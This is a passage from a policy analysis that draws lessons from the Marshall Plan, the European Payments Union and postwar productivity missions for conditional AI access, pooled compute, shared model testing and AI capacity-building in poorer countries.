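If the aid is worth 10, the outside option is worth 1 and *q* is 0.9, a country will accept a loss of up to 8.1 from meeting the conditions. If a rival supplier offers something worth 7, the limit falls to 2.7. If cheating is also hard to detect, so that *q* is only 0.4, the limit falls to 1.2, even though the aid is still worth 10.

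In 1948 *b* was low because American investors would not lend to Europe again. They had lost heavily on their loans there between the wars, nearly half the value by one contemporary estimate. For budgets and exchange rates, *q* was fairly high, because a resident mission could follow them from month to month.

### Conditions on AI access

Dennis and colleagues describe an alliance that would tie AI benefits to safety. Its members would commit to safe development and agree not to pass high-risk frontier models to outsiders. Such an agreement could contain several kinds of condition, some easier to enforce than others. The ratings below are rough judgements.

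| Condition | Recipient's own reason to comply | What the recipient needs | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI systems before using them in public services, and report accidents | Fairly strong | Trained testers | Easy to confirm that a test took place, harder to judge its quality |
| Protect chips and model weights from theft | Strong | Security engineers and secure buildings | Moderate, with inspections |
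| Do not resell chips or pass on models | Weak if resale is profitable | Good customs officers and company records | Moderate for chips, very hard for copied models |
| Do not train a frontier model | Strong for countries that never planned to, weak for ambitious ones | Little beyond records of large data centres | Easy on rented compute, hard on privately owned chips |

Testing and security conditions look most like the German railway case, because they require specific steps the recipient has its own reasons to take. A health ministry wants its diagnostic systems to be reliable, and a data centre's owner wants to prevent theft. Such conditions might bring forward work that a government would have done later.

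The ban on resale is harder to enforce. Malaysia's government might be willing to stop chip smuggling, but smugglers earn a lot by evading the ban, so the government's promise will do little without better customs checks. Paying for those checks may achieve more than threatening to cut off the country's access to AI.

Some countries would give up much more than others by agreeing to a ban on training frontier models. Malawi would give up almost nothing. South Korea might give up a national industry and some of its security, and China would give up its chance of leading in AI. An offer of model access is unlikely to compensate China, which already has strong models of its own.

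AI also has better substitutes than dollars do. An American provider competes with Chinese models that anyone can download, so *a* − *b* may be small for any country able to run them. The difference is probably larger for compute than for models, since a downloaded model still needs chips. It may also be larger for a bundle that includes electricity, training and technical support. Conditions would therefore be more persuasive if the giver attached them to whatever the recipient finds hardest to get elsewhere.

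A cloud provider can monitor the use of its own machines every day, which is a better way to check compliance than any the ECA had. But it cannot see what happens on a recipient's own chips, and AI safety has no close equivalent to a balanced budget as a test. If the rule is simply "use AI responsibly", the two sides will disagree about whether anyone has broken it.

The American record in France also suggests that punishments should come in small steps. Threatening to cut off every hospital and tax office that uses an American model is either not believable or, if the provider carries it out, cruel. A provider could credibly threaten to delay a friendly country's allocation of new compute for the next quarter. Allocating compute in instalments also limits how much a dishonest recipient can collect before the provider notices.

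### An AI counterpart fund

An AI counterpart fund could help pay for the electricity, networks and skilled people that make compute useful. The donor would supply cloud computing credits, and the recipient would match part of their value with its own spending on whatever limits its use of AI.

Suppose a donor gives Malawi $10 million of credits. The government hands half to clinics and universities and sells the other half to local companies at half price. The sales raise the equivalent of $2.5 million in Malawi's currency. The government adds $0.5 million from its budget, which gives the fund $3 million to spend on power lines, internet connections and training. The donor releases the credits in quarterly instalments, each after the government publishes what it spent in the previous quarter.

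Most of the money in this example comes from selling credits, so a poor government does not have to raise a large new tax. Asking Malawi to match the full $10 million, as France had to match its grants, could take money away from schools or clinics. A richer recipient could match more.

The fund would share some of the original's weaknesses. Local currency can pay electricians and teachers, but it cannot easily buy imported transformers or fibre-optic cable. The French agreement therefore let counterpart francs support projects for which American aid or World Bank loans covered the foreign costs. An AI fund would likewise need some dollars alongside the credits.

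A government might also claim credit for a power line it was already planning to build. The two sides could discourage this by counting only spending above the average of earlier years. The donor might exaggerate its generosity by valuing credits at list price when spare computing capacity costs it much less. Valuing them at the price local customers actually pay would be fairer.

Such a fund would do little to restrain a rival. It would mainly help importing countries and some middle powers, which would keep the power lines and trained staff if the credits ended. They would then depend less on the donor, whose leverage would weaken over time. The United States accepted this in the Marshall agreements. The French agreement's stated aim was to free Europe from "extraordinary outside economic assistance". An AI company that profits from dependence may be less willing to accept it, which is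 a reason for a government or development bank to run the fund.

### When does a condition become coercion?

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to force weaker ones into bad agreements. A frontier state could, for example, restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

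Suppose a country could buy AI services worth 6 to it on the open market. The frontier state introduces controls that leave the country with services worth 2, then offers to restore full access if the country accepts conditions that reduce its benefit by 3. The country agrees because 6 − 3 = 3, which is better than 2. But its agreement does not show that it benefited overall, because it would have had 6 if the frontier state had done nothing.

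An offer that adds something new is easier to defend. Marshall aid was mostly of this kind, since Europe had no other way to get the dollars and could refuse, as the Soviet Union did. But a hungry country is less free to refuse, and French ministers felt in 1948 that the Americans were forcing them to act. The Americans also asked for things that mainly benefited the United States, including help obtaining scarce raw materials for its stockpiles.

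A fair deal can also become coercive later if, in an unrelated dispute, the provider threatens to cut off a service that the recipient has come to rely on. The French agreement offered a partial safeguard against this. If either government thought that circumstances had fundamentally changed, it had to consult the other for three months and then normally give six months' notice before ending the agreement. The aid itself remained subject to American law, so France was not guaranteed nine more months of shipments. But this process was more orderly than what happened in June 2026, when foreign users of Anthropic's models lost access immediately.

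Even safety rules made in good faith can entrench inequality. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time. They also note that monitoring built into shared computers would limit a recipient's freedom to use them. Some loss of freedom is unavoidable if the giver is to detect dangerous uses. That loss is easier to justify when the giver accepts the same tests and inspections at home, and much harder when the condition is unrelated to AI, such as how the recipient votes at the United Nations.

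These objections suggest some limits on what a giver should demand. Each condition should address a danger that the shared technology creates or increases, and the agreement should list all the conditions in advance. Someone other than the giver should decide whether the recipient has broken them. The giver would lose some leverage, but recipients would have more reason to trust the offer and build on it.

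### Does everyone already have a claim to benefit?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh object that if everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology, a frontier state that sets conditions on access is demanding concessions for something it already owes people. The conditions may also punish the wrong people. A farmer in Malawi has no control over whether her government lets inspectors into a data centre, and she still has a claim to benefit if it refuses.

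Their argument does not rule out every condition, because they describe the claim as *pro tanto*, meaning that it has weight but other considerations can outweigh it. They accept that some knowledge may be too dangerous to share freely, and suggest that people can benefit from such technology through safer tools and services. They also leave open how the benefits should reach people. A frontier state could therefore refuse to ship chips to a country that will not protect them and still owe that country's people some benefit.

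One way to respect the claim is to provide basic benefits without political conditions and attach conditions only to more powerful technology. The basic benefits could include tools for health care, schooling and disaster warnings, with whatever safeguards they need to work properly. If a government blocked them, a donor could try to work through clinics or charities. Access to the most capable models and to large amounts of compute would come with security and safety rules.

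This would not fully satisfy Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. They hold that claims based on human rights end once people's basic needs are met, but claims based on fairness continue. On their view, a frontier state that supplied a few medical tools and kept nearly all the remaining gains would still owe more.

An unconditional minimum also reduces the giver's leverage, because the recipient keeps that part even if it refuses the conditions. If the whole package is worth 10 and the unconditional part is worth 4, the giver can withhold only 6. But most of the lost leverage would be over countries like Malawi, which were never going to race to build frontier AI. A rival or a capable middle power would care much more about compute, frontier models and security guarantees, all of which could remain conditional.

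## What did Europe's joint institutions add, and what would their AI equivalents do?

Europe's joint institutions worked best when countries had something to gain from one another as well as from the United States. The European Payments Union (EPU), which settled trade debts among its members from 1950, offered both kinds of gain and probably helped trade to grow. Dividing American aid through the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) led governments to open their accounts to one another, but they needed American pressure to agree on the shares. For AI, this suggests that excluded countries would cooperate more readily on pooled compute and shared safety testing than on dividing aid.

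### Why Washington wanted a joint programme

Each recipient's treaty with the United States could influence its budget, but it could not make France and Belgium buy each other's goods. The 16 countries that met in Paris in 1947 disagreed about trade barriers, the future of Germany and how far governments should control the economy. American officials feared that their joint request for aid would be "little more than a shopping list", according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department would accept the request only if the countries promised to reduce trade barriers, share responsibility for the programme and create an organisation to coordinate it, which they did by founding the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC).

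Cooperation could also save dollars. Germany had traditionally sold coal, steel and machinery to its neighbours. They were now getting these goods from across the Atlantic, while German heavy industry ran far below capacity. But the neighbours feared a strong Germany and wanted payment for war damage. Ritschl interprets the Marshall Plan as a commitment device, a way to make promises harder to break. The United States tied its aid to freer trade within Europe, German reconstruction and a standstill on reparations and war debts.

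### How the recipients divided the aid

The OEEC based its yearly recommendation on what governments told it they needed, and the ECA had the final say. All members had to agree on the recommendation, and in 1948 many tried to get round this by lobbying Washington. In a Truman Library interview, the Belgian official Baron Snoy recalled that Averell Harriman, the ECA's chief representative in Europe, told him to stop the lobbying or "you'll not get a cent". Snoy said that from that day governments began "to open our books to each other".

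The first division nearly failed anyway. The OEEC proposed $364 million for the merged American and British zones of Germany, which would have had to pass on $90 million to other countries as exports. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, thought this was too little, and his representative refused to sign. According to Time's *Corrective Lurch*, the other countries called in Harriman, an American official, who persuaded Clay to accept $414 million, with only $10 million to pass on. This raised the zones' net share by almost half.

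Dividing the aid was harder the next year because there was less to share. Countries asked for about $5 billion but expected Congress to provide only $3.7 billion. Britain was running short of dollars and raised its request from $900 million to more than $1.5 billion. Time's *The Big Knife* reported that an OEEC working party proposed $840 million. Britain ended up with an estimated $920 million.

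Snoy and Robert Marjolin, the OEEC's secretary general, wrote that every country would receive less than its own "irreducible minimum". The newspaper report *£1,250,000,000 ALREADY GIVEN* (Papers Past) quoted them as saying that the only solution was an "equitable distribution of the reductions". The members eventually agreed on a formula.

Britain's crisis was real, but dividing aid by stated need also rewards exaggeration. Suppose three countries each need 100, and only 240 is available. If the OEEC cuts every request by the same proportion, each country gets 80. If one country asks for 200 instead, the requests total 400 and each country gets 60% of what it asked for, so the country that exaggerated gets 120 and the other two get 60 each. Opening countries' accounts to inspection makes exaggeration harder. Fixed shares remove the reward for it but ignore real changes in need.

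### Removing import quotas

Most European governments used quotas to limit what their citizens could buy from abroad. A government that removed its quotas alone would risk paying for more imports without exporting more. If they all removed their quotas together, each could expect its neighbours to buy more of its exports.

In 1949 the OEEC agreed that its members should end quotas on half of their private trade with one another by 15 December. Members reached 50% by the end of 1949, 75% by February 1951 and 90% by 1955. These percentages overstate how open Europe was. Tariffs remained, and Time's *Integration* noted that the 1949 target left out a large volume of government trade. A country could also meet a percentage target by first freeing imports that threatened none of its own producers.

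The OEEC's trade code had an escape clause that let a government bring quotas back if freer trade seriously disrupted its economy, or if its debts to other members were growing too fast. The code set no explicit penalty for using the clause. This weakened the promise to remove quotas but made it easier to accept, since no government knew how much harm freer trade would do to its economy.

### How the EPU settled debts

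Countries could not remove many quotas until they had a better way to pay one another. Oatley (2001), in *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe*, describes a network of about 200 agreements between pairs of countries. Each pair tried to balance its trade, with a little credit to cover temporary gaps. When the credit ran out, trade could stop. France stopped all imports from Belgium in late 1947, and Sweden did the same in March 1948.

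The European Payments Union (EPU) let countries use what one neighbour owed them to pay another. If A owed B 100, B owed C 100 and C owed A 80, offsetting the debts left A owing 20, C owed 20 and B with nothing to pay or collect.

| Country | Owes | Is owed | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 to B | 80 by C | Owes 20 |
| B | 100 to C | 100 by A | Nothing |
| C | 80 to A | 100 by B | Is owed 20 |

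A payment of 20 settles debts of 280. Under the EPU, A would owe the 20 to the union and the union would owe 20 to C, so C would not need to worry about whether A could pay.

That worry had held back earlier attempts. In 1948, experts estimated that full netting could cancel $279 million of the $762 million that European countries owed one another. The first round of a voluntary scheme cancelled only $1.7 million, because governments could veto any change to what they paid or received. Creditors such as Belgium did not want to swap a claim on a reliable country for a claim on a poor one. Debtors wanted to stay free to buy from whichever country would still lend to them.

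### Credit, gold and American money

The EPU gave each member a quota, which limited how much it could borrow from the union or had to lend to it. As a debtor country used up its quota, it had to settle more of its debt in gold or dollars, while a different scale applied to creditors.

| Part of the quota | Share a debtor paid in gold or dollars | Share a creditor received in gold or dollars |
|---|---|---|
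| First fifth | 0% | 0% |
| Second fifth | 20% | 50% |
| Third fifth | 40% | 50% |
| Fourth fifth | 60% | 50% |
| Last fifth | 80% | 50% |

The rest was credit. If A had a quota of 100, its debt of 20 would fall in the first fifth, so it would pay no gold. If it owed 60, it would pay 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 in gold and borrow the other 48. But a creditor with the same quota that was owed 60 would receive 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 in gold, so the union would have to supply the other 8.

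Marshall funds covered such gaps, which made the rules of the European Payments Union (EPU) attractive to both creditors and debtors. Under the OEEC's *Agreement on the establishment of a European Payments Union* (1950), the United States provided at least $350 million in capital, less than 3% of all Marshall aid. The ECA calculated that if the EPU's rules had applied between October 1948 and March 1950, creditors would have received $536 million in gold and dollars instead of $152 million, while debtors would have paid $106 million instead of $152 million.

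American officials had hesitated for more than two years before paying for this. They feared that European countries would use the dollars to buy inessential goods from one another, then need more dollars to continue. The rising scale of gold payments was partly an answer to this fear. It let countries borrow cheaply to get through a bad month, but made a lasting deficit increasingly expensive. Once a debtor had used up its quota, it normally had to pay any further deficit entirely in gold.

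### What happened to persistent debtors

A managing board of up to seven people ran the EPU and decided by majority vote. An American representative could join the discussion but not vote. The board's power over governments was limited, because special credits and recommendations to change policy went to the OEEC Council, where any member could block them.

West Germany tested these arrangements almost at once. In the first three months it ran up a deficit of $173 million, more than half its quota, and by the end of October 1950 the deficit had reached $302 million. The board sent two independent experts, Per Jacobsson and Alec Cairncross, who expected Germany to recover by the spring if it tightened its budget and credit policies. The Council then approved a special loan of $120 million in return for a programme to do so.

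The deficit rose sharply again in February 1951, and Germany used the escape clause to suspend its removal of quotas. The board agreed that Germany should cut imports, but wanted it to keep buying from the countries the cuts would hurt most. Germany's position soon improved, and by the end of May it had repaid the loan, five months ahead of schedule.

When Turkey asked for $45 million in special assistance, the board refused to recommend any for June because Turkey's deficit came from a planned investment programme. The board also scrutinised creditors. When Portugal built up a large surplus, the board urged it to relax credit and import more.

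In its first annual report, the European Payments Union (1951) argued that without the union, a satisfactory solution to the German crisis would have been hard to find. The union was judging its own work, and the experts had expected German exports to keep growing anyway. But Germany needed time for its exports to grow, and negotiating separately with each creditor could easily have taken too long.

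### Did the institutions make trade grow?

Between 1948 and 1952, trade among European countries grew more than five times as fast as their trade with other continents, according to De Long and Eichengreen. They do not estimate how much of this growth the joint institutions caused.

The EPU cannot explain the whole figure, because it began operating only in July 1950. Production was recovering throughout the period, so countries had more to sell, and West Germany was returning as a supplier. Countries that lacked the dollars to buy American goods also looked for substitutes within Europe.

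According to the European Payments Union's own records, its members ran up about $3.2 billion of monthly surpluses and deficits with one another in the first year. The union cancelled $2.1 billion of this by offsetting debts between countries or from one month to the next, so only $1.1 billion required credit or gold. Trade among members was worth nearly 30% more in the union's first nine months than in the same months a year earlier, partly because prices rose after the Korean War began.

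Belgium provides the best evidence that payments had been an obstacle. Before 1950, some countries had restricted Belgian goods because they could not pay for them. In the EPU's first year, Belgium's exports to most of these countries grew far more than its exports to countries that had never imposed such restrictions. A general boom would not explain the difference, though exports to some of the restricting countries may have grown quickly because they started from a low level.

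The EPU and the removal of quotas probably explain much of the change in trade patterns among European countries, but their share of the overall growth is unknown. Their separate effects would also be hard to measure, because governments were more willing to remove quotas once they had credit to pay for the extra imports.

### Where integration fell short

American officials wanted far more than this. In October 1949, Paul Hoffman asked for a single market of 270 million consumers, with no quotas or payment barriers and eventually no tariffs (*Statement by Paul Hoffman at the 75th OEEC Council meeting*). He said governments would also have to coordinate their budgets and monetary policies, because free trade would not last between a country with high inflation and one with falling prices. He wanted a programme early in 1950. Time's *In the Anteroom* judged that economic revival had succeeded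 spectacularly but that "integration had so far failed".

The EPU met one of Hoffman's requests by cushioning temporary trade deficits. Members kept their tariffs and control of their budgets. The Americans had wanted the EPU's board to have more power over national policies, but both debtors and creditors resisted because neither knew which side would have a majority.

Progress towards freely exchangeable currencies was slow too. American planners expected the EPU to tighten its settlement terms and give way to a freer system after about two years, but it did not tighten them much until 1954, and it lasted until 1958. Ritschl describes a sceptical line of research, led by Milward, which holds that Europe emerged from the plan as a largely protectionist bloc under French leadership.

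Deeper integration began with a smaller group of six countries, which formed the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952. It developed into today's European Union. Hoffman had encouraged such groups, provided they raised no new barriers against the rest of Europe. The OEEC may have helped by getting officials used to working together, but six countries could also agree much more easily than all the OEEC's members.

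### A recipient-run body for AI

An AI version of the OEEC would divide compute and model access among the recipients. It might work like this:

1. A frontier state and its companies promise a total amount for three years.
2. Each recipient explains what it would use its share for, and what staff and electricity it has.
3. The recipients question one another's plans and agree on a division.
4. The providers accept the division unless it breaks security rules that they published in advance.

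Most of the arguments would be over compute, because an hour on a chip can go to a clinic in Malawi or a hospital in the Netherlands, but not to both. Giving the clinic an account with an AI company, by contrast, takes nothing from the hospital unless the provider is short of capacity.

Need would also be harder to measure than it was in 1949, when officials could start from each country's dollar deficit. No similar figure exists for comparing the needs of a Malawian clinic with those of a Korean laboratory. The recipients could publish how much compute each used, return unused hours to the common supply and base part of the next allocation on that record. But this would favour countries that already have skilled users, so the body might reserve a fixed share for beginners.

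A threat like Harriman's would be less effective today, because a country could turn to China and a close ally might expect a private deal with the United States. Each private deal would give other countries a reason to lobby Washington instead of negotiating with one another. The United States would therefore have to refuse some of its allies' requests for such deals.

### A pool of unused compute

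In a compute pool, countries would lend one another machines they were not using. Suppose two countries each own 100 units of compute. Each needs 150 units for half the year and 50 for the other half, and their busy periods do not overlap. Working alone, each can use 100 in its busy half and 50 in its quiet half, an average of 75. If they share, each gets everything it needs, an average of 100. Compute use rises by a third without any new chips, though sharing would add nothing if both countries were busy at the same time.

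Netting saved gold in the EPU because members owed each other money, and those debts could cancel out. A compute pool would instead gain by filling idle machines, since netting cannot bring back an hour of computing that someone has used. There may not be many idle machines, because commercial owners try to keep expensive AI chips busy, so the pool would probably have to rely on universities and public computing centres.

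The EPU's rules would still be useful. Each member could borrow a few hours of compute on credit, then pay a rising share of the cost in cash as it borrowed more. A donor could provide a reserve of compute, so that a country that lent hours in March would be sure to get them back in September. This reserve would serve the same purpose as the $350 million in American capital did for the EPU.

Malawi has few machines to lend, so it would become a permanent debtor to the pool. The EPU's board told Greece that its deficit was a long-term problem the union's resources could not solve. The United States had given Greece an opening balance of $115 million in the EPU for this reason, and a donor could likewise give Malawi an opening balance of compute. The pool would suit middle powers better, since they have machines and can repay what they borrow.

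Members would also need to trust one another. A lender might worry that a borrower would train a dangerous model, and a borrower might worry that a lender would read its medical records. They could limit the size of each job and keep sensitive data in their own countries. A limit on training would matter even more if the pool grew large, because several middle powers together might have enough compute to join the race to build frontier AI. The United States would be unlikely to supply a reserve without such a limit.

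### Shared evaluation

Countries could also share the people and machines needed to test AI systems. If ten countries each assigned 15 specialists to test the same model, 150 people would be doing much of the same work. A joint team of 30, plus three people in each country to check local languages and laws, would total 60.

Test results are easier to share than compute because one country can use them without leaving less for another. A joint team could also settle disputes about facts, as Jacobsson and Cairncross helped to do in Germany. If two countries disagreed about whether a model was too dangerous to use in hospitals, both could look at the same test results.

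The team would depend on AI companies for access. A company could refuse to let it test a model before release, or give it a version with stronger safeguards than customers get. Detailed results might also help attackers, so the team would have to keep some of them secret, even from the public in member countries. Shared testing would give excluded countries better information about frontier AI, but no power over its development.

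### How this compares with other proposals

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed four models for international AI institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on safety.

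| Marshall-era function | AI counterpart | Closest model from Ho and colleagues | Main difference from that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEEC division of aid | Recipients allocate compute and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Recipients decide who gets what |
| EPU credit and netting | Members lend unused compute | Frontier AI Collaborative | Members supply one another |
| Joint examination of debtors | Shared testing of AI systems | Advanced AI Governance Organization and AI Safety Project | Tests first serve countries that use AI |

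Ho and colleagues' institutional models focus on what an international body could provide or regulate. The Marshall Plan evidence also raises the question of what its members would do for one another. The evidence is less useful for safety standards, because the EPU could measure a country's debts every month, whereas a safety inspector has to judge how an AI system might behave in situations nobody has tested.

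### Does recipient control build cooperation?

In 1948 and 1949, giving recipients control of the aid mostly moved the quarrel over it from Washington to Paris. This had some value because governments had to show one another their accounts and defend their requests. West Germany's vice-chancellor, Franz Blücher, later said of the OEEC that "European men came together, knew each other, and were ready for cooperation". By 1951, governments were sending officials to explain their trade policies to the EPU's board.

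It is hard to say how much the earlier arguments over aid contributed to this, because the same governments also feared the Soviet Union and wanted to sell one another more goods. The trade motive may be the hardest to reproduce. Belgium and France were each other's customers, whereas most countries that import AI buy it from the same few suppliers and have little AI to sell one another. If a joint body only divided up American compute, its members would argue over their shares and have little reason to keep cooperating afterwards.

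Countries would therefore do better to start with shared testing, then set up a small compute pool among those with machines to lend. Both could build the records and working relationships needed to divide donated compute fairly. They would also leave members with something they could use if the donor withdrew. A committee of recipients could not have restored access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but a pool of their own machines running downloaded models would have kept working.

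## Did the productivity missions work, and what would the AI version be?

The productivity missions seem to have worked well for the firms that took part. In Italy, firms that sent managers to the United States were still pulling ahead of similar firms fifteen years later, while firms that instead got American machines stopped gaining after about ten years. An AI version would teach hospitals, companies and ministries how to reorganise their work around AI, alongside any chips or model access they received.

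### Who travelled and what they learned

A productivity mission was a US-sponsored visit by European managers or workers to learn American production methods. Britain was the first country to send them. In 1948 Stafford Cripps, the chancellor, and Paul Hoffman of the ECA set up the Anglo-American Council on Productivity, with members from employers' groups and trade unions in both countries. The council sent teams of British managers, technicians and workers to American plants and published their reports.

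A larger programme for all of Western Europe followed. American investigators had studied more than 200 factories in five European countries and found methods that American firms had used in the 1920s. James Silberman, an official at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, concluded in 1949 that bad management was a worse problem than war damage. *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023) reports that 1,500 tours brought about 24,000 Europeans to the United States between 1952 and 1958. Marshall aid had ended or was about to end when these tours began, so they were as much a follow-up to the plan as a part of it.

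A typical team had 15 to 20 managers from the same narrow industry in different countries. They toured for four to six weeks with a project manager, a secretary and an interpreter, and spent about three days a week in factories. The organisers chose plants that made goods Europeans could sell at home, on a scale the visitors might reach within ten years. The hosts showed their current methods, though they sometimes withheld the latest ones.

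The lessons came from Training Within Industry, a course the US government had run for its wartime suppliers. It taught managers to set standard procedures, motivate workers and keep improving how jobs were done. Much of this was mundane, such as servicing machines before they broke and keeping track of orders.

Each team then wrote a technical report on what it had seen, with details such as plant layouts and how long machines stood idle. American experts visited the firms for up to three years afterwards to give advice and check whether they were using the new methods.

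The cost of the missions is uncertain. Giorcelli puts it at $300 million in 2020 dollars, or $12,500 per visitor, but also at 1.5% of Marshall Plan spending. On her figures, that share would be about $2 billion, or roughly $80,000 per visitor. Even the higher estimate is a small part of the plan's spending.

### Why some unions and firms held back

Giorcelli reports only brief resistance to the programme in Britain and great enthusiasm everywhere else. Much of her account comes from Silberman, whose findings had helped to inspire the programme, so it may overstate the enthusiasm. The Communist-led union federations in France and Italy opposed the productivity drive.

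Workers had reason to be suspicious. A 1949 American report, quoted in Giorcelli (2016), *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, estimated that Italian firms used between 50% and 400% more workers than their output required. A union could easily have read that as a forecast of redundancies. The Italian firms that sent managers abroad ended up employing more people than similar firms that did not, but nobody could have known this in 1950.

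About 40% of eligible Italian firms never applied for help, and two-thirds of the firms that didn't apply were family-managed.

The programme made two concessions that probably reduced the resistance. Each country had a national productivity commission with leaders from government, business and labour, which gave unions a say in how the programme worked. Firms could also adopt only the American methods that suited them. Giorcelli thinks this freedom was the key to the programme's success, but no group of firms had to adopt every method, so nobody can test the idea.

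### How a budget cut created a test

Firms that apply for management training may be more ambitious than others, and might have grown faster even without it. The published version of the paper, Giorcelli (2019), avoids this problem by using an unexpected budget cut in Italy to compare firms that had all wanted the same help but did not all receive it.

In 1951, small and medium-sized manufacturers in five Italian regions could apply to send managers to the United States, to buy American machines with a cheap loan, or to do both. Of the 6,065 eligible firms, 3,624 applied:

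- 809 asked for management training.
- 1,190 asked for machines.
- 1,625 asked for both.

A committee rejected only 30 of the firms that applied. Then, in December 1951, the United States restricted the programme to one province in each region because the Korean War had strained its budget, and applicants in the other provinces received nothing. In total, 532 firms received management training, and 386 of them also received machines.

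The comparison is fair only if the chosen provinces resembled the others. The organisers had looked for average provinces because they wanted the pilot to predict results for the whole country. In an online appendix, Giorcelli compares the provinces on 11 measures, including war damage, the number of factories and the share of firms involved in the Communist strikes of 1948, and finds no significant differences. The firms had also been growing at similar rates before the programme.

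Giorcelli's 2016 draft found that firms that had never applied for the training did no better in the five chosen provinces than elsewhere. With so few provinces, a local boom in one or two could be mistaken for an effect of the training, but a boom should have helped these firms too.

### What happened to the Italian firms

After fifteen years, 90% of the firms that had sent managers to the United States were still in business, compared with 68% of those that lost their place. These figures come from Giorcelli's summary of the study, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, published by Microeconomic Insights. The trained firms also had higher sales. Their productivity rose by 15% within a year, relative to the comparison firms, and the gain reached 49% after fifteen years. After the initial jump, that is nearly 2% of extra growth a year.

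The study measures productivity by revenue, after allowing for labour and capital, so a firm that only raised its prices would look more productive. The 2016 draft adjusted for this and found smaller gains with the same pattern over time. Another bias probably understates the trained firms' lead, because more of the comparison firms closed and the survivors were likely to be the better ones.

An American bottle-washer could clean and sterilise 200 bottles a minute, while European machines took three minutes to wash 50 and did not sterilise them. Firms paid 5.5% interest on the loans, compared with a national average of 9%. The firms' productivity rose gradually for ten years and then levelled off.

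These firms got machines and could also send engineers and technicians to the United States for four to seven weeks to learn to operate them. The Italian study therefore compares learning to operate machines with learning to run a business.

More than 90% of the trained firms adopted the new management methods within three years and were still using them after fifteen. Their success made banks more willing to lend to them, which let them invest in equipment. It also led more of them to hire professional managers.

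Firms that received both training and machines gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. A donor with a limited budget may still raise total output more by providing just one of them to more firms. Suppose machines alone raise a firm's output by 10, training alone by 20 and the two together by 40, and that machines cost 3 per firm and training costs 1. A donor with 120 to spend could give both to 30 firms, for a total gain of 1,200, or train 120 firms, for a total gain of 2,400.

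Management training helped most at larger firms that had started out less productive, while machines on their own helped most at firms that were already productive. This may be because less productive firms could not make full use of the machines.

### How far do these results reach?

The budget cut makes the comparison between applicants fair, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about firms that did not apply. Applicants had 59 employees on average, compared with 32 for non-applicants. They were also about 25% more productive and had more than twice the sales. In Campania and Sicily, the two southern regions, 47% of eligible firms applied, compared with more than 60% in the other three regions.

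Firms that did not apply might have gained more from training, since they had more to learn, or less, if their owners did not want to change anything. The results are therefore a good guide to voluntary training but a poor guide to compulsory training. They also leave out Italy's smallest workshops, because firms needed at least ten employees to qualify.

The gains hardly spread to other firms. Managers rarely changed jobs, and 88% of those who had visited the United States were still at the same firm fifteen years later. Firms also had no reason to explain their new methods to competitors. So the missions could transform a few hundred Italian firms without doing much for the rest of the economy.

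Evidence from other countries is weaker. Firms in Britain, France, Germany and Italy reported that the programme raised their productivity by 5–10% a year, but these reports had no comparison group, and all of Europe was recovering at the time. In her 2023 paper, Giorcelli compared Italian firms with the American companies that had hosted them. The American companies were 52% more productive in 1951, but by 1960 the two groups looked fairly similar.

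The size of this catch-up is unclear because the paper gives two conflicting figures. In one place it says Italian productivity grew 7.8% more than American productivity over ten years, and in another that the gap closed by 7.8% a year. The yearly figure would have eliminated the Americans' lead in less than six years. Giorcelli treats the result as a correlation, because nobody matched visitors with hosts at random.

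### Soviet machines, with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to equip Chinese factories with its best machinery and train the people who would run them. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 of these plants, all in the steel industry, for four decades.

The aid was delayed because fires and floods destroyed equipment before it left the Soviet Union, and the experts' interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. In July 1960, as relations with China collapsed, the Soviet government withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

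Three of the plants were meant to copy the same works in Volgograd. Baotou got its blast furnace and Soviet teachers, and an American visitor in the early 1960s described a modern complex with systematic quality control. Tangshan got its furnace but no teachers, and the same visitor found workers there copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and producing an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan's furnace was destroyed by fire before delivery, so the plant kept using old equipment.

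The wider results follow the same pattern. For about six years, plants that received Soviet machines but no training did better than plants that received neither. Their advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that received both were about 20% more productive than the machine-only plants within 20 years, and about 50% more productive after 40.

The trained plants lasted because they could improve on what the Soviets had given them. They developed new ways of making steel and replaced obsolete Soviet equipment with modern machinery. As part of the training, engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and Soviet experts were meant to stay for three years on average.

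The comparison is persuasive because the three groups of plants looked alike beforehand, and accidents and delays, more than merit, decided which plants missed out. But China had little access to Western technology until 1978, which made the ability to repair and improve machines unusually valuable. The study also cannot show what training alone would have achieved, because no plant received training without machines.

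In China, unlike in Italy, the knowledge spread from the trained plants to their suppliers and customers, which also became more productive. This is probably because a steelworks gains when its suppliers improve, whereas an Italian textile firm gained nothing by teaching a competitor.

### Why AI access may not be enough

Chips and model access are like the machines in these studies, and knowing how to reorganise work around AI is like the training. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the skills, firms and institutions that a country needs to turn technology into output. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF paper by Imam and Temple (2026), argues that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends more on this capacity than on access. It points out that a technology can spread widely without closing the productivity gap.

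AI has spread quickly to middle-income countries. They accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took 20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. But the report warns that even with imported AI tools, productivity will rise slowly where power supplies, schools and institutions are weak or where there is little data in local languages. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) also found that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

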